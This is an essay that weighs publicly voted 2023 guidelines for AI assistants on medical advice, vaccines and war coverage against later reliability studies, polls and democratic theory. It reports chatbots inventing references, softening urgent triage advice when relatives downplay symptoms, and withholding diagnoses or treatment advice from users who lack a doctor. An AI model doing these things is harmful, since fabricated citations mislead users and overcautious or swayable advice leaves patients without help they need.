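The largest test of chatbots with real users is a randomised study from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine facing one of them at home and decide what to do. Some used a chatbot, chosen at random from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Cohere's Command R+, while a control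 group used any source they liked.

| | Chatbot alone (%) | People using a chatbot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9 | under 34.5 |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3 | under 44.2 |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The chatbots had most of the medical knowledge needed, but it didn't reach users in conversation. They often mixed good recommendations with poor ones, and people struggled to tell them apart. Their answers also changed dramatically with small differences in wording, such as whether a user said a headache had come on "suddenly".

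This casts doubt on two of the medical clauses. One has the assistant offer a diverse range of relevant information without a diagnosis. If people already have trouble picking the right suggestion out of several, a wider range could make choosing harder. A short list with the most likely cause first might help more, but it comes close to the diagnosis the clause forbids.

The other clause requires the assistant to ask at once, in unclear cases, whether the user is in an urgent and life-threatening situation. A man with a bleed on the brain may think he has a bad headache and answer no. A doctor would ask when the headache started and how quickly it got worse. The clause therefore relies on patients to judge how serious their condition is, which is difficult and which they are poorly placed to do. Two-thirds of participants supported it, which is understandable because the problem only becomes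 obvious when one imagines the patient's reply.

Bean and colleagues didn't test either clause, so these are inferences. Their study design would suit such a test, with half the participants using an assistant that follows the 2023 guidelines and half using the same assistant without them.

The models are also old (Command R+ dates from 2024), and newer ones may be better at asking questions. But more medical knowledge wouldn't have helped these users much, since the chatbots alone already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. Developers also can't rely on multiple-choice tests or simulated users in place of human trials, because neither predicted where real people would go wrong. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that developers should test a user's first contact with a chatbot separately, instead of inferring success from the accuracy of diagnoses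 or final answers.

The very popular instruction to suggest a doctor helps only if people then go, and researchers know little about whether they do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that studies of self-diagnosis and adherence to chatbot advice relied largely on what people intended to do, not on what they did. In a poll by the American health research organisation KFF (2026), 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. The poll had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the chatbot's advice made any difference.

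Some users turn to a chatbot because they can't see a doctor. In the same poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health gave the cost of care as a major reason, as did 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. An assistant that told these users to see a doctor would be following the guidelines, but it would help them more by naming a free clinic. The vaccine guidelines have a clause on local medical resources, with 77% support, but the medical guidelines have no equivalent for ordinary illness.

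### Do chatbots behave as the medical guidelines require?

No company promised to follow the 2023 guidelines, so a chatbot that departs from them isn't breaking a rule. Audits still show how much chatbots' ordinary behaviour differed from what participants approved.

In February 2025 researchers put 250 questions to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok, divided equally among cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They published the results in BMJ Open. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers.

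The chatbots almost always sounded certain and gave few caveats or disclaimers, although 81% of participants in the medical vote wanted an assistant to always say that it isn't a doctor and can be wrong. The chatbots' references were, on average, 40% complete, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list. The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common bad answers are.

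Invented references remain a problem in newer models. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, published in August 2026, reports that 18 to 50% of ChatGPT's references and 10 to 58% of DeepSeek's were fabricated. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. The questions were all about one skin condition, so the rates may not hold for other topics. But the results suggest that adding the clause on links to a model's instructions isn't enough to put it into effect, because a model that has to provide a link but can't find one may make one up.

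The evidence on emergencies is more recent and more disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for medical questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and insurance, and whether a friend played down the symptoms. Three doctors set the correct level of urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that in more than half of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the doctors did. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

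In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the headline error rate of 51.6%. It came from 33 wrong answers out of 64, on only four cases with 16 versions each. The test also forced the tool to reply with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and forbade it to ask questions.

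The researchers ran the same four cases through six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia.

| Format for the four emergency cases | Under-triage, six models (%) |
|---|---|
| Original wording, reply with a letter | 17 |
| Patient's own style, reply in ordinary prose | 50 |
| Patient's own style, reply with a letter | 21 |

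Every prose answer graded as a failure had told the patient to get care the same day. The graders had to fit this advice into the four categories and chose C, care within 24 to 48 hours, so prose answers appear to do much worse. The format had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in only 10 of 75 trials when they had to pick a letter, but in all 75 when they could write freely.

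How often a model follows the clause on emergencies therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. Even doctors may disagree about the correct answer. A physician who reviewed 15 disputed responses chose a level of care within the test's accepted range for only six. Under the clause, the assistant should help a user call emergency services if the situation is urgent and life-threatening, but there is no standard for how sure the assistant has to be.

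Other findings from the ChatGPT Health study don't depend on those four cases. The tool's alerts for a suicide helpline appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. A clause on giving hotline details in a mental health crisis got 76% support, but an assistant that behaves like this fails the people who most need those details. In borderline cases, the odds that the tool changed its recommendation were almost 12 times as high when friends or family played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

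The tool also erred in the other direction, recommending too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have treated at home (*CARE-Bench*, 2026). Under the 2023 guidelines, this would hardly count as a mistake. An assistant that sent everyone with a cold to a doctor would fully comply with a rule to always suggest one, but it would be useless for deciding who needs to go.

### Who relies on the advice

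Far more people are exposed to these failures than in 2023. In KFF's poll of May 2026, 29% of American adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) puts the share who ever do so at 34%. A West Health-Gallup poll reported by HealthLeaders' *Americans turning to AI to supplement healthcare visits* (2026) found 25%, so the exact figure depends on the question. Pew's survey gives the most detailed breakdown:

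| Group | Use chatbots for health (%) |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 44 |
| Aged 30–49 | 40 |
| Aged 50–64 | 32 |
| Aged 65 and over | 17 |
| White | 29 |
| Black | 35 |
| Hispanic | 39 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 56 |
| High school or less | 23 |
| College graduate | 44 |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 60 |
| Equally excited and concerned | 45 |
| More concerned than excited | 21 |

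Hispanic adults use chatbots for health more than White adults do, but the 2023 samples included too few Hispanic respondents to report their views separately.

Attitudes to AI also affect how to read the medical vote. Multiplying each attitude's share of the public by its rate of use suggests that, among people who ask chatbots about their health, about 16% are more excited than concerned about AI, 50% feel both equally and 33% are more concerned. If people with each attitude still voted as they did in 2023, 72% of these users would support the medical guidelines, compared with 66% of the whole public and 75% of the original Prolific sample. The sample therefore represented these users better than it represented the public.

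Users and non-users differ even more in how much they trust AI. In KFF's earlier poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Presumably, some people trust AI because it has helped them, while others try it because they already trust it.

Users already have some doubts about chatbots, though. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* that Americans consider healthcare providers more accurate than any other source. Healthcare Dive reports that in the same survey, 23% of people who use AI for health information rated that information not too or not at all accurate. Among frequent users, 45% considered it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who use AI only sometimes or rarely. The people who would benefit most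 from a reminder that the assistant can be wrong have probably seen it most often and stopped reading it.

### Vaccine advice after the authorities split

The vaccine guidelines rank medical societies' guidance above every other source. In 2023 this hardly made the assistant contradict the government, because the CDC published its childhood vaccine schedule with the approval of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical societies. A parent who asked the CDC or the AAP got nearly the same answer.

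That changed in 2025, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary. In May he announced that the CDC would stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and began appointing new ones. The AAP published its own vaccine schedule in August. In November the CDC changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. The medical societies rejected that statement. In January 2026 the government cut its recommendations for every child to vaccines against 11 diseases, down from 17, while the AAP kept recommending the dropped vaccines.

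| A parent's question, January 2026 | Federal advice | AAP's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Should my healthy one-year-old have a Covid vaccine? | Decide with a doctor | Yes |
| Should my newborn have the hepatitis B vaccine if I tested negative? | Decide with a doctor | Yes |
| Should my healthy child have a flu vaccine every year? | Decide with a doctor | Yes |

The dispute then went to court, where a federal judge temporarily suspended the appointments of thirteen members of the committee, KFF reported in 2026. Federal advice could change again, and an assistant that learned it from older text might then give outdated advice.

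The ranking of sources still works if read literally. The assistant should follow the AAP, because the ranking doesn't mention the CDC or any other government agency. But under another clause, the assistant should provide evidence from various sources, without claiming a definitive answer, when there is no medical consensus. There is still a consensus on most childhood vaccines if only doctors and researchers count towards it. If the CDC counts too, there isn't, and the assistant should present both positions. Two developers could therefore follow the same guidelines faithfully and build assistants that give parents different answers.

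The term "medical society" is also imprecise. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a small group with conservative politics, has long opposed compulsory vaccination. The clause covers only guidelines by medical experts "who have reviewed all research", which probably excludes most of that group's statements, but someone has to decide which guidelines meet that standard.

In 2023, the choice of authority seemed to matter little in the first vaccine dialogue. One participant wanted the assistant to refer people to the CDC, and another wanted information only from the American Medical Association. Both replies were among those that tied at 55% agreement. Among people under 34, 46% agreed with each reply, compared with 63% for the CDC and 62% for the Medical Association among those aged 55 and over. These age gaps are only suggestive, because each group had little more than 80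 people. But they were nearly identical for a government agency and a doctors' organisation, as one would expect if people saw both simply as the medical establishment.

People now have more reason to distinguish between the CDC and medical societies. In 2023 Democrats trusted the CDC on vaccines far more than Republicans did, but national polls have since shown a steep fall in trust among Democrats, which has greatly narrowed the gap. Democrats still trust medical societies more than Republicans do. A clause that puts the societies ahead of the CDC may therefore look more partisan than it did when large majorities in both parties supported the vaccine guidelines. It could also have become more popular among Democrats, who can no longer assume that the CDC will agree with their paediatrician.

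The 2023 vote is still decent evidence that people prefer reviewed professional guidance to one doctor's opinion, but poor evidence that they would side with the AAP against the government, because participants had little reason to consider that choice. A new vote could settle this by showing half the participants the original clause and the other half the same clause with "even when federal agencies disagree" added. If the addition lowered support from 73% to 55%, the original support depended largely on the authorities agreeing with one another.

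The split also makes compliance harder to measure. The chatbots in the BMJ Open audit did best on vaccines and cancer, but the researchers asked their questions in February 2025, before the federal changes. They could still score answers against a scientific consensus that the CDC and the societies broadly shared. An auditor today would first have to decide whether to count an answer that repeats the CDC's page on autism as wrong. The evidence supports counting it as wrong, since large studies in several countries have found no link between vaccines and autism, but an assistant that treats official health agencies as reliable by default could easily give that answer.

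### Neutrality in a war

Under the guidelines on wars and conflicts, the assistant should favour international news agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press (78% support) and should not take sides (84%). Both instructions sound straightforward to an American reading about a war that does not involve the United States.

In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited Russian state media or other sources with ties to the Russian state, and loaded questions drew more such citations than neutral ones. These citations appear to violate the instruction to avoid politically affiliated sources. However, the clause on balance also requires varying viewpoints "with direct quotes and linked sources", and an assistant can hardly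 explain the Kremlin's position without quoting it. The citation count also doesn't show whether an answer attributed a claim to the Kremlin or presented it as fact.

In a larger audit, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 whole answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31%. These rates may not apply to questions about wars, because the audit covered news in general. The journalists' employers also compete with chatbots for readers, so they have a stake in how well chatbots perform. Still, faulty attribution matters a great deal in a war, because readers can hardly judge a casualty figure without knowing who supplied it.

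Even an assistant that relied only on Reuters wouldn't seem neutral to everyone. Reuters generally avoids calling an attacker a terrorist unless it is quoting someone. An Israeli whose relatives died on 7 October 2023 may see that as taking a side, while a Palestinian may object to Reuters using the Israeli army's terms for an air strike. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked prison for contradicting the official account of what the government calls a "special military operation", so calling it a war can be a political statement.

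News agencies also depend on the warring parties for much of their information. For most of the war in Gaza, Israel kept foreign journalists from entering independently, and international agencies relied on local reporters and on death tolls from the Hamas-run health ministry. An assistant that avoids all politically affiliated sources has to leave out the ministry's figures, the Israeli army's figures and most of what is known about the number of dead. If it accepts those figures once Reuters has reported them, it still relies on the same sources and only links to a different website.

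Another clause, with 78% support, requires the assistant to provide relevant international laws, rulings and declarations. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's aggression against Ukraine and demand that Russia withdraw. An assistant that mentions this is following the guidelines, but a supporter of the invasion will say it has taken sides. So the clauses can't all mean treating the parties equally. They are more consistent if neutrality means reporting what independent institutions have established, even when it favours one side. Participants weren't asked about that reading, though I think most would have accepted it.

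Everyone who voted on these guidelines lived in the United States, which has supplied weapons to both Israel and Ukraine. Their agreement shows what Americans of different parties and religions consider fair, but not what people under attack consider fair. Developers could ask people on each side of a conflict directly, as Konya and colleagues did with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024, and look for answers that both sides approve of about equally. In Russia, fear would distort people's answers. Choosing answers by equal approval can also favor the wrong one, since an account of a massacre that leaves out who committed it may offend fewer people than an accurate account.

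## What broad support establishes about whose values to follow

Even an account of a massacre that both sides approve of can be false, so the popularity of a guideline doesn't settle whether an AI model should follow it. A supporter of the 2023 guidelines needs an argument that leads from the votes to the models. Konya and colleagues don't set one out step by step. They do write that their core motivation is to make it more likely that the future "aligns with the will of humanity", and they see aligning governments and AI systems with informed public will as a means to that end. Their reasoning could run as follows:

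1. Large majorities in every group support the guidelines.
2. A rule that large majorities in every group support has a claim to govern an assistant they all share.
3. No stronger claim counts against it.
4. Developers should therefore make their models follow the guidelines.

The first premise is close to true for the 19 groups in the study. Allowing for sampling error, support among people like those on Prolific was at least 64% in each group for medical advice and at least 68% for the other two subjects. The premise is less true of groups the researchers didn't compare, since only 54% of participants who were more concerned than excited about AI backed the medical guidelines. A defender could weaken the first premise from "large majorities" to "majorities", but that makes the second premise harder to believe.

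Defenders of the second premise can mean either that wide agreement is evidence that a rule is right, or that it makes a rule legitimate. A developer may fairly apply a legitimate rule to people who disagree with it, even if a better rule exists. The premise can't mean that a popular rule is always a good one, because in the survey of Ann Arbor and Tallahassee, over 75% of voters in both cities wanted to let only taxpayers vote on tax-supported projects.

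### Whether majorities tend to be right

The best-known argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to a majority vote between two options, such as guilty and innocent. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that one voter's mistakes don't make another's more likely. If both hold, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

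Suppose three voters are each right 52% of the time. All three are right in 0.52³ = 14.1% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.52² × 0.48 = 38.9%, so the majority is right 53% of the time. With 1,000 voters, 520 are right on average, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 16. The majority is wrong when fewer than 500 votes are correct, which happens about 10% of the time. The table gives the majority's reliability for other cases, with a coin toss to break ties.

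| Number of voters | Each right 48% of the time | Each right 52% of the time | Each right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% | 55% |
| 101 | 34% | 66% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | under 1% | over 99% | over 99% |

The theorem also implies that if voters do slightly worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Anyone who cites it in favour of a guideline therefore has to show first that people do better than chance on that question, and the vote itself can't show this. For example, 64% of participants supported the ranking of medical sources. If they voted independently and were all equally reliable, either the ranking is good and each had about a 64% chance of being right, or it is bad and each had about a 36% chance. Only outside evidence, such as studies of how often each kind of source is wrong, can show which.

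The ranking at least concerns something researchers could check. Dietrich and Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that the main metaphysical assumption behind results like Condorcet's is that an objectively correct alternative exists. It is much less clear that there is a correct answer on how graphic an account of torture should be. Participants also voted on whether they supported each clause, which is not quite the same as judging whether it was right.

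Independence is a bigger problem, because everyone who voted had read the same background material. Suppose such material is sound 80% of the time, and that 60% of readers judge correctly when it is sound but only 20% do when it is misleading. Each reader is still right 52% of the time (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%), as in the example above. But the majority is right only when the material is sound, which is 80% of the time, and adding a million voters would not raise that figure.

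Leaving people uninformed would be the wrong response. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Evidence makes people better judges, but it gives them the same blind spots if they all see the same evidence. Having two teams that disagree each write background material, and giving each version to half the participants, would reduce the problem.

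Bridging support also offers some protection against error. Republicans and Democrats tend to follow different news outlets and distrust different institutions, so if both say that medical journals are more reliable than drug companies, a partisan mistake is an unlikely explanation. Their agreement is better evidence than the same number of votes from one party. It doesn't protect against mistakes that people in both parties easily make, such as expecting a patient to know whether his headache is life-threatening.

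### Why a rule might apply to people who think it is wrong

Even if the ranking of medical sources is the best possible one, a man who trusts his own doctor more than any medical society could still ask why his assistant should follow it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the belief that knowing better entitles someone to be in charge, and the same objection applies to a crowd that knows better.

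Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough either. A developer could treat everybody equally by tossing a coin to choose between two sets of guidelines, but most people would still prefer a vote because they expect reasons to influence its outcome. Estlund's own view combines fairness with this responsiveness to reasons. He holds that democratic decisions have authority because they come from a procedure that tends to do better than chance, and because everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept that it does. He doesn't rely on Condorcet's theorem for this.

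The 2023 process did several things well by that standard. Doctors corrected a draft, participants read reasons for and against, and the last step was a simple count. But nobody had given the process any authority. OpenAI had said in advance that the results wouldn't bind it, and most Americans never knew about the votes. Only members of Prolific could take part, so citizens didn't have the equal chance of a say that a random sample would have given them. Reweighting the answers can't change that.

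In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) discuss the study alongside similar experiments. They object to letting a language model turn many opinions into one consensus statement, because someone who dislikes the result can't inspect how the model reached it. In an ordinary vote, she can at least see that she lost and by how much. They also suspect that model-written statements win approval partly because the statements are vague enough to hide disagreement and participants in a friendly, low-stakes experiment are willing to compromise.

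The objection about inspection applies to the drafting, where GPT-4 summarised the replies that had scored well in every group, but not to the final votes, which people cast. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models pick up the most frequent points in a text but tend to miss rare, important ones. If only two of 250 participants explained that they couldn't afford a doctor, the selection of popular replies would probably have excluded their point before GPT-4 wrote its summary, and people could not then have voted for a clause about it.

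Agreement may also depend on circumstances that change. John Rawls distinguished two kinds of agreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In a modus vivendi, rival groups accept common terms because none can impose its own. Rawls thought that Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other on that basis, and that either side would have stopped if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, each group supports the terms for moral reasons drawn from its own religion or philosophy, so it would keep to them even if it gained power.

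The vaccine guidelines had 87% support among Democrats and 72% among Republicans, but these figures don't show whether supporters agreed with each clause or accepted some as a compromise. A survey could find out by asking participants which clauses they would keep if their own party alone wrote the rules. For example, a Republican who would then drop the ranking of medical societies had accepted it only as a compromise.

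Rawls was writing about constitutions and reasonable citizens, not AI assistants and survey majorities. He warned against fitting principles to whatever opinions people happen to hold, which he called being "political in the wrong way". Starting with a search for what every group already accepts comes close to this. If most people in every group give little thought to the uninsured, guidelines chosen this way will include little about their needs.

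Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, brought these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. He discusses three ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus across the world, perhaps based on human rights. Another is social choice, which combines people's actual opinions through voting or similar methods. The third is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be.

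Konya and colleagues relied on people's actual opinions, and a vote behind a veil of ignorance might have gone differently. A participant with a good family doctor loses little when an assistant declines to give treatment advice, but someone who might turn out to be uninsured and two hours from a clinic has more reason to want careful instructions as a fallback. A final vote could approximate the veil by showing each participant a randomly drawn user's income, illness and distance to the nearest doctor, then asking which rule would serve that person best.

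A more basic objection is that an assistant isn't a state. Newspapers don't poll the public before they change their house style, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. Lazar and Manuali accept that democratic equality matters far more for the use of state power than for how chatbots converse. The newspaper comparison is weaker when a few companies supply most assistants and their rules are similar. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology, comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason for imposing few rules that limit intellectual freedom. I think the objection weakens the public's claim without removing it. People may not have a right to vote on an assistant's tone, but they have a stronger case when every major assistant refuses the same request.

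### The people who did not say yes

For each set of guidelines, between 19 and 25% of participants did not say yes. A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people. In the medical vote, about half of those who did not say yes were unsure, and a developer mainly owes them a better explanation. The other half said no and have a more serious complaint.

John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) about the "tyranny of the majority", which he thought could work through social pressure as well as law. He did not think a larger majority had more right to silence dissent. Even if everyone except one person agreed, they would have no more right to silence him than he would have to silence them. The dissenter might be right, or partly right, and even if he were wrong, arguing with him would remind the others why they believed what they did.

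Mill would allow society to restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to other people. The refusal to help with weapons and explosives (90% support) meets that test because it protects others. But the rules against telling a user that she may be dying (72%) and against giving her a diagnosis (63%) are mostly for her own good, so on Mill's view even near-universal support wouldn't justify imposing them on her.

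Mill also discussed the sale of poisons, a case quite close to medical advice. He thought the law could require a warning label, because a buyer can't wish not to know that the product is dangerous. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because a certificate would always be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. A reminder that the assistant isn't a doctor is like the label, while withholding a diagnosis until the user sees a doctor is more like the certificate.

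Mill's distinction suggests a practical way to treat the minority, even though a company that declines to give a diagnosis isn't banning anything and a wrong diagnosis can do harm. Rules for the user's own protection could be defaults that an informed adult can switch off. Rules that protect others would have to stay on for everyone, but the developer could publish its reasons and give opponents a regular chance to challenge them.

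Such chances matter most for people who keep losing. According to Lazar and Manuali, seeing that a vote was fair gives the losers a strong reason to accept the outcome, but a weaker one if they belong to a persistent minority. Among participants more concerned than excited about AI, 27% said no to the medical guidelines and 19% were unsure, while 5% of the more excited participants said no. If companies keep asking panels of enthusiasts, worried people will probably lose most votes, even though they outnumber enthusiasts five to one nationally.

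### The check against human rights

Human rights are the usual protection against majorities, so Konya and colleagues were right to have GPT-4 check the guidelines against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table lists GPT-4's ratings for each set of guidelines.

| Set of guidelines | Consistent (%) | Neutral or unrelated (%) | Conflicting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 13 | 87 | 0 |
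| Wars and conflicts | 27 | 73 | 0 |
| Vaccine information | 15 | 85 | 0 |

Checking the medical set against the Declaration's 30 articles required 330 comparisons, and GPT-4 found something relevant in about 43 of them. Most of the others paired texts that could hardly have conflicted, such as a rule on first aid and the right to marry.

Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas through any media". The guidelines on wars and conflicts, with 88% support, require the assistant to decline requests for classified information. A journalist might ask about leaked documents that show an army hiding civilian deaths. Declining her request may be justified, since Article 29 permits some limits on rights, but the two texts are clearly in tension. GPT-4's output listed no conflict for this comparison or any other.

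Konya and colleagues could have tested whether GPT-4 was able to find conflicts by adding a few clauses that plainly violate the Declaration, such as one that gives medical information only to citizens. If GPT-4 had caught nine out of ten, its finding of no conflicts would be much stronger evidence. But checking clauses one at a time would still miss harm that comes from combining them. A rule against treatment advice and a rule to refer people to professionals are each harmless to someone with a doctor, but together they may leave someone who has no doctor without help, even though Article 25 mentions medical care. The check therefore gives the minority little protection, and a review by a human rights lawyer with a list of difficult cases would give more.

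### Americans and everyone else

All the votes in 2023 came from the United States, but companies offer the same assistants in most of the world. If a rule's legitimacy depends on the agreement of the people it applies to, American votes can at most support a rule for Americans.

The same clause can mean different things to users in different countries. One clause on wars, which 78% of participants supported, has the assistant explain the "legal requirements and obligations of the user's member state". An American may think of treaties or rules on arms exports. For a Russian user, the clause covers the law that punishes people for contradicting the army's account of the war, and for a Ukrainian man of 30 it covers conscription. The survey did not ask people in either position, who might want this information but also worry about how the assistant presents it and who can read the conversation.

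Consulting people worldwide is possible. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of online deliberation with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The organisation describes its samples as representative of the globe and asks people for reasons as well as opinions. It found that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher.

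This doesn't mean people want chatbots or their makers to choose the rules. In the same index, 55% trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Some respondents may live under governments that few people trust, which would make it easy for a chatbot to be trusted more than the government. The published index also doesn't report a vote on the 2023 guidelines, so worldwide support for them remains unknown.

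A worldwide version of bridging support would need far larger samples. Dividing 6,000 people equally among 70 countries gives about 86 per country, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. If true support were 70% in every country, the lowest measured figure would still be about 58% by chance. Researchers could compare a few large regions instead, but then India's many religious communities would be averaged into a single "South Asia" figure.

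Giving every country equal weight isn't obviously fair, because the people a rule affects most have a better claim to shape it than people far away. For the clause on directing users in war zones to food and shelter, surveying a few hundred people who have lived through a siege would be more useful than surveying thousands who haven't. Siege survivors may know that a published list of shelters can also help an attacker. Other rules, such as the one against producing fake news reports about a conflict, affect readers everywhere, so a worldwide sample makes more sense for them.

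### What OpenAI did with the public's proposals

OpenAI has gone further than a trial vote by using public input to revise its Model Spec. In February 2025, it said that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had led to some changes, although they didn't yet reflect broad perspectives. After a larger study that year, in which people ranked answers, OpenAI staff adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. They distinguished clarifying an existing rule from changing a principle, and warned that public input is less likely to change rules with higher authority levels.

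OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's announcement, describes three of the proposals:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | The existing wording left this unclear |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
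| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Not adopted at that stage | Needs more research and safeguards |

Many participants favoured the second proposal, and a large share supported the third. Of the three, OpenAI accepted the one that clarified its existing policy and held back the two that would have permitted more. It had respectable reasons for this. Participants had judged single answers, and someone who likes a campaign message written for her has no reason to consider the effect of ten million such messages. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the assistant.

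Later events make it harder to say what role the public's view played. In October 2025, less than two months after the announcement, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults after all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying the company is "not the elected moral police of the world", and compared the approach to film ratings, which leave adults free while protecting the young (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By March 2026 OpenAI had retreated from the plan. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), one analyst pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. Another, the law scholar Gus Hurwitz, saw the retreat first as "a pure business decision" at a time when the company didn't want to alarm investors.

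OpenAI postponed a popular proposal, embraced it and then dropped it within about seven months. The public's 2025 rankings may have influenced each step, but pressure groups, investors and product plans evidently did too. A consultation that a company is free to ignore still provides useful information, but it gives the public no authority over the result.

The 2023 guidelines seem to have had even less direct effect. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. In the first, OpenAI credits several improvements to public input from the 2025 study, but none of the four entries mentions the guidelines on medical advice, vaccines or wars. OpenAI may have learned from the method, and some of its current rules resemble the 2023 clauses, but any sensible company would have a rule about giving suicidal users a helpline even without those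 guidelines. There is no evidence here that any laboratory adopted one of the three sets.

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from its own 2023 public exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. It had used the participants' full constitution in a research model, not in the product.

### Who should decide

The case for following the public's view is strongest on questions of value. Medical training can't settle whether frankness matters more than comfort, and a vote is a fair way to decide such questions when everybody has to live with one answer. The case is weaker when people have to predict what will work.

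Experts are better placed than the public to judge such guidelines. Mill proposed extra votes for the educated, but few people today would agree, partly because, as Estlund argues, knowing better doesn't give someone the right to rule. The 2023 participants, however, often chose to defer to experts. They voted to rank sources as doctors do and, with 65% in favour, to let the assistant explain CPR only with instructions that public health authorities have approved in advance. Expert judgement therefore has public backing, which participants could withdraw if the experts disappointed them. They might well want to reconsider now that American health agencies and medical societies disagree.

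Companies know things that neither group does, such as how users try to get round a rule and whether a model can reliably guess users' intentions. They can also act within days. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better, with guidance from mental health experts. Later that month it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant and that users can't override. Delaying either change for a vote could have led to deaths.

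That same section shows the danger of leaving everything to the company. In the Global Dialogues, 67% of people used AI for emotional support at least monthly, which suggests that OpenAI set a fixed limit on something most users do. The limit may be a good one, since one in seven respondents reported having a friend whose AI use had led to reality-distorting experiences. But OpenAI staff approve the Model Spec's final text, and they have an interest in where the limit lies because one of the document's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate".

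Letting users choose an assistant's values avoids much of this problem, and Altman's remark about moral police is an argument for doing so. User choice works when the user understands and bears the consequences, but it fails when other people would be harmed, because someone who wants propaganda against his neighbours will choose an assistant that writes it.

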